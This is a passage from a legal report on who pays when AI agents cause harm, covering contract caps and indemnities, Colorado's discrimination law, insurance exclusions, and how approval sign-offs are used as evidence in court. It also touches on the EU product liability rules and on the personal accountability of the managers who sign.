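| Claims that the customer covers | Claims about the customer's data, or about use that breaks certain rules | Claims about the customer's applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |

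Neither company's indemnity would help the hotel, because a flood does not involve intellectual property. The hotel would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages, which would be subject to the exclusions and the cap. Anthropic's limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, and to "any damages arising out of or related to" the terms. This broad wording gives the developer a good argument that the limits also cover contribution claims.

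It is less certain that the exclusion would cover the hotel's payment to the shop. The hotel could argue that the payment was a direct result of a fault in the model, so only the cap applies. Even if it won, it might recover little. If it had paid the developer $5,000 over the previous year, the cap would limit its recovery to $5,000 of the developer's $100,000 share.

The customer's indemnity can matter more than the cap. Under the May 2025 agreement, a vendor that builds an agent on OpenAI's model must cover outsiders' claims "related to" its application, and the cap does not limit this obligation. If the developer in the hotel example had the same term, then even under proportionate liability it could pay the shop $100,000 and ask the vendor to reimburse it. Reimbursement would raise the vendor's cost to $400,000. The vendor might resist, because California courts generally require clear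 wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness.

Anthropic's version is narrower. Its customers have to cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules, but not every claim about a product built on the model. They also don't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own willful misconduct or violation of the law.

### The customer's duty to supervise

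Anthropic and OpenAI both leave customers to decide how closely to watch the model. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purposes, including where a person should review the outputs. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes customers solely responsible for how they use outputs.

OpenAI, also an agent vendor, has separate rules for its agents. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, cover "dots" and related agentic features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agents, and is responsible for the actions they take on its behalf. It must also oversee them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". If an agent buys something, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must monitor its accounts for errors.

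These duties leave the customer a lot of discretion because they do not state how many actions someone must review, or how quickly. A sign-off is a good place to record what the customer considered appropriate and why. The hotel might decide that a person must approve every change to the water supply, while the agent can adjust room temperatures by itself.

A customer can do the review and still miss the problem, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Making the hotel contractually responsible for catching the agent's mistakes doesn't make its staff better at catching them. The vendor can do more to help them, for instance by showing a clear warning before the agent reopens a locked valve.

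An approver should also check whether the agent is a beta version, because the May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services, and OpenAI's current service terms exclude them from its indemnities. The sign-off should identify the version of the terms as well as the agent's version, because Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, and sooner if the law changes.

### The squeezed middle

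A company can owe its customers more than it can recover from its suppliers, and it bears the difference. A&O Shearman calls application developers and deployers in this position the "squeezed middle". An application developer may try to reduce the difference by limiting its liability to customers.

Suppose the hotel belongs to a large chain that refuses the $60,000 cap. To win the contract, the vendor agrees to reimburse the chain for any loss beyond the chain's own share of fault. After the flood, the vendor owes the hotel $400,000, which covers its own $300,000 share and the developer's $100,000 share. The vendor pays the developer $20,000 a year for the model. If the developer's exclusion applies, the vendor recovers nothing from the developer. If only the developer's cap applies, the vendor recovers $20,000 and bears the remaining $380,000.

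A deployer can likewise owe its customers for losses that it can't recover from its suppliers. If a company like PocketOS promises its customers that their data will be safe, but its suppliers exclude liability for lost data, the company bears the cost of that promise alone.

Much like critics of strict liability, the developer can defend its terms by pointing out that a $20,000 fee cannot pay for every accident its customers might have. But a cap weakens the developer's incentive to fix faults, especially faults that customers never learn about.

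The vendor could offer the hotel less generous terms, charge more, buy insurance, or ask the developer for a higher cap on particular risks. It could also change the product so that the agent needs a person's approval to operate valves. That would reduce the loss for everyone, whereas the other measures only change who pays for it.

Before signing, the hotel's approver should compare the worst plausible loss with what the hotel could recover. A flood could cost $1,000,000, of which the hotel could recover at most $60,000 under the vendor's contract. A form that mentions only the vendor's "shared responsibility for safety" would not show the gap of at least $940,000.

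### Where the law limits these bargains

England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A limit on liability for other losses caused by negligence has to be reasonable. When judging a cap, courts consider whether the business had the money to pay a larger claim and whether it could have bought insurance.

The ban on excluding liability for death and injury protects victims, but not necessarily other companies. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), a negligent excavator driver killed a man at a quarry, and the man's widow recovered damages from the driver's employer. The Court of Appeal allowed the employer to pass the cost to the business that had hired the excavator and driver, because the widow kept her compensation either way. A hotel and a vendor can therefore agree which of them pays for a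 guest's injury, as long as the guest can still recover damages.

An English hotel may not be able to rely on the 1977 Act against every supplier. Anthropic's terms, for example, specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the United Kingdom, and California law for American customers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court ruled that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. This will seldom help a deployer, because a vendor whose agent floods a shop was probably careless but did not intend harm.

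### Colorado's rules for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between deployers and developers according to their relative fault when someone proves unlawful discrimination under state law. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

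The act uses "developer" more broadly than this report does. A vendor that sells a hiring tool is a developer, and so is a company that designs or markets a component for such tools. But the maker of a general-purpose model is not a developer if a vendor built the model into a hiring tool without the maker's actual knowledge.

Suppose an employer uses an agent that rejects older applicants, a court awards them $1,000,000, and the fault is again 60% the employer's, 30% the vendor's and 10% the model developer's. The employer had promised in its contract to cover any claim against the vendor, which would make it pay the vendor's $300,000 as well as its own $600,000. The act makes that promise void because it would protect the vendor from liability for its own part in the discrimination. A vendor's promise to pay for the employer's discrimination would also be void.

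A developer has a defense if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the employer had bought a general office agent and set it to rank applicants, the vendor might owe nothing under this section and the employer could bear the whole $1,000,000. The vendor could also enforce the employer's indemnity for such a use if it had given the employer the documents the act requires. These include the tool's intended uses, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review.

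Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that developers will define intended uses more clearly in their contracts. Because neither side can shift its share of the fault to the other, the law firm also expects companies to test their systems and set up internal controls, even though Colorado no longer explicitly requires this. A restriction in the small print may not protect a vendor whose advertisements promote the agent for use in hiring, because the employer can argue that it used the agent as advertised.

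The law does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, as Dupree and Bates (2026) explain in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Goodwin goes too far in writing that it rules out such liability. If existing law let the applicants collect everything from the employer, the vendor might invoke a $60,000 cap against the employer's claim for contribution. The employer could reply that the cap effectively protects the vendor from liability for its own discrimination, and that the law forbids such protection. The vendor could point to another clause of the law, which preserves other contract terms between businesses. No court has had the chance to decide this yet.

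The act does not give individuals a new right to sue, so applicants have to use existing discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, such as telling people that a company is using the technology. It is unclear when that enforcement will begin. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that in April a federal court paused enforcement of the 2024 law that this act replaces, until the court rules on a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block that law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that the attorney general's agreement to wait extends to any replacement law. xAI has to file its request within 28 days of the state's formal rulemaking.

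The state has nevertheless kept the January date in its draft rules of October 6, as Crenshaw (2026) notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the statement is not binding. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the date in *A view from DC*. The pause concerns the attorney general's enforcement, so it should not stop a court from dividing fault in an applicant's own lawsuit.

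### Insurers' exclusions for AI

The Colorado act expressly allows companies to insure themselves against these claims, but they may not be able to find coverage for discrimination or other harm caused by agents.

A general liability policy covers injuries and damage to other people's property, so it would normally cover damage from a flood. The standard American version would not cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because it does not count electronic data as property. Technology companies buy professional liability insurance for customers' financial losses, and employers buy separate cover for discrimination claims. Professional policies commonly exclude liability that exists only because of a promise in a contract, so they may not cover a vendor that agreed to pay the developer's share.

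Many older policies don't mention AI, so insurers and customers are left to argue about whether the ordinary wording covers it. Some insurers now want to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, which Verisk defines as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

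The hotel's agent runs on a language model, so it probably meets that definition even though the damage came from water. If the hotel's policy contained the broad exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay, and the hotel would have to pay the $940,000 itself. The hotel might argue that a missing alarm caused the flood, but insurers usually answer such arguments by pointing out that "arising out of" requires only a loose connection.

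The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and the management of employee benefits. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, and extends to claims that a company's rules or training on AI were inadequate. If shareholders sued a hotel's directors for approving the agent carelessly, this exclusion could remove their cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. These filings show only what an insurer may do, so a deployer has to read its own policy, and reread it at each renewal.

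Insurers worry about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hotels, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 million flood. It expects ten floods a year and needs about $1,000 from each hotel to pay for them. If the floods are independent, a year with 30 would be extremely rare. Now suppose all the hotels use the same agent, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a faulty update floods the shop next door to every hotel on the same night. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but when the accident happens, the insurer owes $10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

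### Insurance designed for AI

Other insurers see the same gap as an opportunity. In 2025 a Canadian start-up, Armilla, began offering cover for failures of AI tools, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests the model and pays out if it then performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

A policy of that kind would suit a company that fears a vendor's update will make its agent worse. It might not help the hotel if the agent had always been prone to reopening locked valves. In that case, the agent would not have become worse before the flood, and the hotel would need a policy that covers the damage regardless of how the agent had performed in tests.

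The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. A company that wants certification has to document its safeguards and let outsiders try to make its agent misbehave, and the tests continue after certification. This insurer also wants to see a sign-off, and the standard requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval, name a person accountable for each, and keep evidence of the approval. The start-up has a commercial interest in both the standard and the insurance, and it will take years of claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

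An insurer also has a reason to read the deployer's contracts. After paying the shop, the hotel's insurer can usually take over the hotel's claims against the vendor and developer, but it gets only the rights the hotel had. If the vendor's cap applies, the insurer recovers $60,000 instead of $300,000, so it may charge the hotel more for accepting a low cap. Standard American policies also forbid the policyholder from giving up such claims after a loss, so the hotel should consult its insurer before it settles with the vendor.

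### How a sign-off can affect cover

A signed approval can contribute to a company losing its insurance cover, and it does not create cover on its own. Insurers ask questions before selling a policy and rely on the answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer's chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only for its firewall and not for its servers. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy as though it had never existed, so no judge ruled on the dispute.

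An application for AI insurance could create the same problem. If the hotel tells its insurer that a person approves every change to the water supply, but its sign-off lets the agent open valves alone, the insurer can compare the two documents after a flood. Whoever completes the application should have the sign-off in front of them. If the policy requires notice, they should also tell the insurer when the hotel gives the agent more authority.

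English law also requires a business to volunteer important facts when it applies for insurance. Under the Insurance Act 2015, these include facts known to its senior managers or the people who arrange its insurance, and facts that a reasonable search would reveal. For example, an engineer might note in a risk acceptance that the agent reopened a closed valve during testing. The finance manager who applies for insurance may never have seen that document, but a reasonable search would probably have found it.

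If the hotel left out the test result by mistake, the amount the insurer must pay depends on what it would have done had it known the result. Suppose the hotel paid a premium of $20,000 and the insurer would have charged $25,000. The insurer can reduce its payment to 20,000 ÷ 25,000, or 80%, of the claim. On a $1,000,000 claim, it pays $800,000 and the hotel pays $200,000. If the insurer would have refused to cover the hotel, it can return the premium and pay nothing. If the hotel hid the result deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can pay nothing and keep the premium.

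A policy may also require safeguards, such as a person's approval for any purchase above $500. The 2015 Act protects a business whose failure to comply had nothing to do with the loss. If the hotel ignored the rule on purchases and the agent then caused a flood, the insurer could not normally refuse the claim for that reason. It could refuse if the policy required a person to approve changes to the water supply and the hotel had let the agent make them without approval.

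Writing down a risk can also raise the question of whether the loss was an accident. Standard general liability policies in the United States exclude damage that the insured business expected or intended. Knowing that a flood is possible is generally not the same as expecting one, so the hotel should not lose its cover for describing the risk honestly on a form. But if the agent has already reopened the valve twice and the approver lets it continue without a fix, the insurer could argue that the hotel expected the third flood.

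## How approval records are used in court

After an agent causes harm, both sides can use the deployer's sign-off as evidence. The deployer can offer it to show that someone studied the risk and chose reasonable safeguards, while the injured party can offer it to show that the company knew about the danger and could have removed it cheaply. The outcome will depend largely on what the rejected safeguards would have cost and whether the approver had a good reason for rejecting them.

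### Learned Hand's test

Judge Learned Hand turned this comparison of cost and danger into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak.

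The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it does (L). The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

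Suppose an accounting firm's agent can delete clients' files. The assessor estimates a 2% chance each year of a mass deletion that would cost $5,000,000, and restricting the agent's access would cost $15,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year, more than six times the cost of the restriction. If the approver accepts the risk anyway and the agent deletes the files, the clients' lawyers would have little need for an expert witness, because the firm's own signed form records the probability of the loss (P), its size (L) and the cost of preventing it (B).

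Such a large gap might also support a claim of gross negligence. The court in *Graf v. Elgin, Joliet and Eastern Railway* later cited Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) for the idea that omitting a precaution is grossly negligent if the precaution costs much less than its expected benefit. The Supreme Court reversed *Conway* on other grounds. A finding of gross negligence matters because some contracts, including OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, lift their liability caps for it.

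### Where the formula gives no clear answer

A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so its cost should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent. If restricting the agent's access cut the chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5%, it would prevent an expected loss of 1.5% × $5,000,000 = $75,000. The firm would still have been careless not to spend $15,000 on the restriction.

The burden also includes lost usefulness. If the restriction meant that staff had to clear out old files by hand, at a cost of $90,000 a year, the full burden would be $105,000 and accepting the risk could be reasonable. The form would then help the firm, provided someone had entered the staff cost before the accident. A more common mistake is to count only the company's own losses. If the firm counted the $500,000 it expected to lose but not the $4,500,000 its clients would lose, it would put the expected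 loss at $10,000 and wrongly conclude that the restriction was not worth buying.

The probability is usually the least certain number, because few companies have run an agent long enough to know how often it fails. An approver can sometimes decide without an exact figure. If a $15,000 restriction would prevent every deletion, and a deletion would cause a $5,000,000 loss, the restriction is worth buying whenever the annual chance of a deletion is above 0.3%. An estimate of 0.5% to 5% is therefore precise enough to justify buying it. The formula cannot settle the matter if the estimate runs from 0.05% to 5%, because that range includes values on both sides of 0.3%.

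Jurors also judge an accident's probability after it has happened. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants deciding in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, but 57% of those who knew that a flood had occurred thought the city was negligent for omitting it. A deployer can use a dated estimate, with the evidence behind it, to show how likely the accident seemed beforehand.

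Hand put no figures on P, L or B in *Carroll Towing*. He noted that the danger varied with the weather and the crowding of the harbor, and that an attendant had to go ashore at times. American judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them the formula. English courts weigh similar factors. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not liable for a ball that hit a woman in the road outside, because players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years.

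### What the Ford Pinto memo was

To apply the formula to fatal accidents, a company must put a price on life, and jurors may object to that price. The usual example is a memo about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found earlier changes unprofitable.

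The magazine published the analysis as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford had estimated that an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued those benefits at $49.5 million, based on $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle. In the common account, Ford had calculated that paying the families of burned Pinto drivers was cheaper than repairing the car.

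That account is wrong. The table's heading refers to a test for fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over, but the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* summarizes the research of Gary Schwartz, a law professor who corrected the story. Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on life. The memo covered American vehicles in general and did not consider lawsuits. Ford built the car in the best-known Pinto case in October 1971, so the memo, which dates from 1973, came too late to influence it.

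*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) arose from a crash in May 1972, when Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount.

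Ford's real records showed that the Pinto's fuel tank had leaked in crash tests at 21 miles per hour. A report for a management meeting in April 1971 recommended delaying protection for the tanks of all Ford cars from 1974 until 1976. The protection would cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. Engineers had "signed off" on the Pinto to their supervisors, who did the same to theirs, up to the vice presidents and Lee Iacocca, who had conceived the car. The crash results went up the same chain. The court found enough evidence that managers knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it, which California law required for punitive damages.

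The California Court of Appeal also allowed evidence that a deployer might expect a judge to exclude. One document was a cost study for a different car, which a former Ford executive said applied equally to the Pinto. Another showed a crash test in which a fuel pipe broke. No such break occurred in Gray's car, but the test helped show what Ford knew about the design. By the same reasoning, a claimant might use a test of one agent as evidence of what a company knew about another agent built on the same model.

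Some scholars doubt that anyone at Ford made the decision for which the jury punished the company. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (1999), Lee and Ermann argue that Ford never decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the car was a routine result of separate departments doing their work. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), by the philosopher John Danley, cites Schwartz's finding that the Pinto's overall death rate in 1975 and 1976 was below the average for cars of its size. But by Ford's own later figures, the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about a fifth above that of comparable cars. After an accident, a row of signatures can make many small choices look like one deliberate choice. Signers can limit this by recording which question each of them decided.

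### How an injured party obtains the records

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain material that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The accounting firm would probably have to hand over the risk acceptance, earlier drafts, test results and staff messages about them. The clients' lawyers could also ask the approver under oath why the final form rated a risk "low" when the assessor's draft had put it at 2%.

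A company's approval record is easier to use against the company than in its favor, because courts generally admit a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. To use the record itself, the company usually has to show that staff make such records routinely and at the time of the events. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train engineer's statement about a crossing accident because the railroad had taken it mainly for use in litigation. A court is therefore more likely to let a company use an approval signed before launch than an explanation written after an accident.

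A company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, Rule 37 lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell jurors to presume that they were unfavorable, or decide the case against the company. Ag
ent logs need particular care because software often deletes old logs automatically.

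Rule 407 generally prevents a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness, but it does not protect a risk acceptance signed before the accident. If a rental firm sued Railway in federal court, for example, it could not use Railway's new 48-hour delay on deletions to prove carelessness. It could use the delay to show that such a safeguard was feasible if Railway disputed this.

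English courts also order the parties to exchange documents. A standard order includes documents that harm a party's own case, so a deployer cannot disclose only its favorable test results.

### When a lawyer's involvement protects a document

Companies sometimes send a risk assessment to a lawyer in the hope of keeping it secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. For example, suppose an accounting firm's agent deleted files in a test. The firm could withhold an email asking its lawyer whether it would be liable for a deletion, but telling the lawyer about the test would not let it withhold the fact that the agent had deleted files.

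American law separately protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. A routine sign-off would rarely qualify because the company needs one anyway. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged it. The court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons. England has a comparable rule. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered a railway to disclose its report on a fatal accident because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

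Privilege can keep a company from using its best evidence. If the company tells jurors that it launched the agent because lawyers had reviewed the risks, it will usually have to disclose the review. It is safer to put the technical assessment and the legal advice in separate documents, because the company may want to show the assessment to a court.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Courts in many European countries have traditionally given claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts have. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, narrows the difference for people who claim that a defective product harmed them.

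Suppose a vendor's home agent turns off a family's heating in January, and the pipes freeze and burst. The family must first present enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as a thermostat record of a command to switch off at 2 a.m. If the family asks, the vendor must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include its test results and the sign-off for the release. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and can require the vendor to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The vendor may also have to compile evidence it already holds into a new document.

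The family normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In five situations, the court presumes part of this unless the vendor proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. | The product was defective. |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. | The product was defective. |
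| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. | The product was defective. |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect. | The defect caused the damage. |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. | The defect, the causal link or both. |

The last rule matters most for agents. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and say that a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

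A vendor that kept poor records could lose in more than one way. If it has test results but withholds them, the court should presume a defect. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it is still unclear whether minor failures to disclose will have the same effect as missing key information. If the vendor never tested the agent, it can argue that it had nothing to disclose, but the family could then rely on the difficulty of proof, and the vendor would have little evidence to answer with. A product that lacks legally required logging functions also counts as breaking a safety rule, and the AI Act will require these functions in high-risk systems once those duties start.

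Companies should keep these records for a long time, because an injured person can generally bring a claim up to ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for six months, which would be far too short for a company that also counts as the manufacturer.

The disclosure duty applies to both sides, so a vendor that shows it needs evidence for its defense can obtain relevant evidence from the family. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If an injured person sues only the vendor, whether that person can see the deployer's sign-off depends on national law. National courts have not applied any of these rules yet. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt them, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*.

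### Credit for following a framework

A few statutes reward companies for following a recognized method of managing risk. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, mainly bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide. A company is not liable under the act if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing or feedback from others. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognized framework.

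This credit is narrow. It does not help a company that followed the framework but failed to notice the violation before the attorney general did, although every company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. It also seems unlikely that a company would discover its own intention to discriminate, though the clause might help one that learns an employee set up an agent to discriminate.

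The act lets only the attorney general enforce its main rules and gives injured people no right to sue. A client whose files the accounting firm's agent deleted would have to bring an ordinary claim for breach of contract or negligence, and the act would not give the firm a defense. The firm might still need its sign-off for an investigation, because after a complaint the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, the measures used to judge its performance, its known limitations, and the company's monitoring and safeguards.

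Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business whose cybersecurity program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework has a defense to negligence and similar claims that poor security caused a data breach. The law was written for stolen data, so the defense may not apply if an agent deletes files without anyone stealing them.

Where no statute applies, following a framework is evidence of care but does not settle whether a deployer was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer could likewise complete every step of NIST's framework and still be careless if it ignored a $15,000 restriction.

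### Whether these rules discourage honest assessments

Companies may respond by writing less down. Two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court issued a decision encouraging manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz believed that many companies hesitate to do so because jurors find such weighing unconscionable. The economist Kip Viscusi tested jurors' reactions in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages against a car maker that had analyzed costs and benefits before omitting a safety feature. In 1999, a real jury in Los Angeles ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion over a fuel-tank fire, after seeing an engineer's memo that put the cost of fire deaths at $2.40 per car. The judge later reduced the punitive part to about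 $1 billion.

Keeping no records is also risky. Failing to assess an agent can itself be negligent, and the approver would have to explain the decision from memory, perhaps years later. An American judge may penalize the company for destroying records, and a European court may presume a defect if the company withholds them.

This reply is convincing for ordinary compensation but less so for punitive damages, which in California depend on what managers actually knew. If Ford had never crash-tested the Pinto, it would have been careless, but Grimshaw would have had a harder time proving that it consciously disregarded danger. A company that cares only about punitive damages has some reason not to look for faults. But it would then miss faults it could have fixed, and have more accidents.

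The accounting firm's sensible response to an embarrassing form is to spend the $15,000. The decision is harder when a precaution costs $400,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $100,000. The firm has a good legal argument for omitting that precaution, and an honest record supports it. But some jurors will see only a company that put a price on other people's losses. The record will look better if it shows that the firm counted its clients' losses in full and bought the cheaper safeguards.

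Lawmakers could protect some honest assessments. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives legal privilege to the analyses of errors that hospitals send to approved safety organizations, but not to patients' original medical records. A similar law for agents could cover reports of near misses that companies share with one another. It would have to exclude the sign-off, the test results and the logs, or a company could hide what it knew about a danger by sending those records to a safety organization.

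## What happens to the person who signed

An employee who carelessly approves an agent seldom has to pay for the harm, because the injured party can usually recover damages from the employer. The employee is more likely to lose their job. But regulators, prosecutors or shareholders can sometimes pursue individuals. These include senior managers of financial firms in Britain and, in the United States, executives in a few tightly regulated industries, directors and officers who ignore warnings, and people who hide what they know.

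### Why the employer usually pays

If Maria Keller carelessly approves the retailer's agent and its mistake injures a customer, the retailer is vicariously liable, but Keller may also be personally liable. Few claimants sue the employee, because the employer has more money and is usually insured. If the customer has lost only money, the claim against Keller is weaker, because only the retailer made promises to the customer.

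In theory, the employer could then recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a driver reversed a truck into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords allowed it to recover the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or willful misconduct. California law requires employers to cover the losses and legal costs that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs.

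Keller's job is less secure. In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, including a customer's anger. In England, an employee who has worked for the employer long enough can claim unfair dismissal, and a record of what Keller read and asked before signing would help her case.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalize bank executives, partly because committees had made the important decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

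Each firm must divide its key activities among named senior managers and ask a regulator to approve those managers. A Statement of Responsibilities specifies what each manager is accountable for (Mills, 2026, *The Mills Review*). If a bank's agent fails, the regulator can therefore look up whom to question.

To penalize a senior manager for a firm's failure under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in question, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but replaced that rule before it took effect. The regulators can also enforce conduct rules, one of which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that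 their part of the business complies.

"Reasonable steps" is deliberately flexible. According to the law firm Doyle Clayton, the FCA considers record keeping, oversight, challenge and the management of resources, and a manager can be at fault for doing nothing. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, which removes the protection Keller would normally have. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate criminal offense, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

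The government is simplifying the regime. It consulted on reducing the number of posts that need advance approval, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. A first set of changes took effect on April 24, 2026, but BCLP's *SM&CR 2.0* (2026) notes that the regime's purpose is still to reinforce individual accountability.

### The failed migration at TSB

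TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a new platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015.

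The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes several early warnings. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contracts with those delivering the work. In October 2017, TSB's chief risk officer reported to the board that the bank still could not understand its exposure to SABIS's services. That month, Abarca and other executives also reported faults in the few services TSB had already moved. Testing had missed some defects, and recovery had been too slow. TSB postponed the main migration, and Abarca played a major part in that decision, but the new timetable soon slipped too. The bank never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

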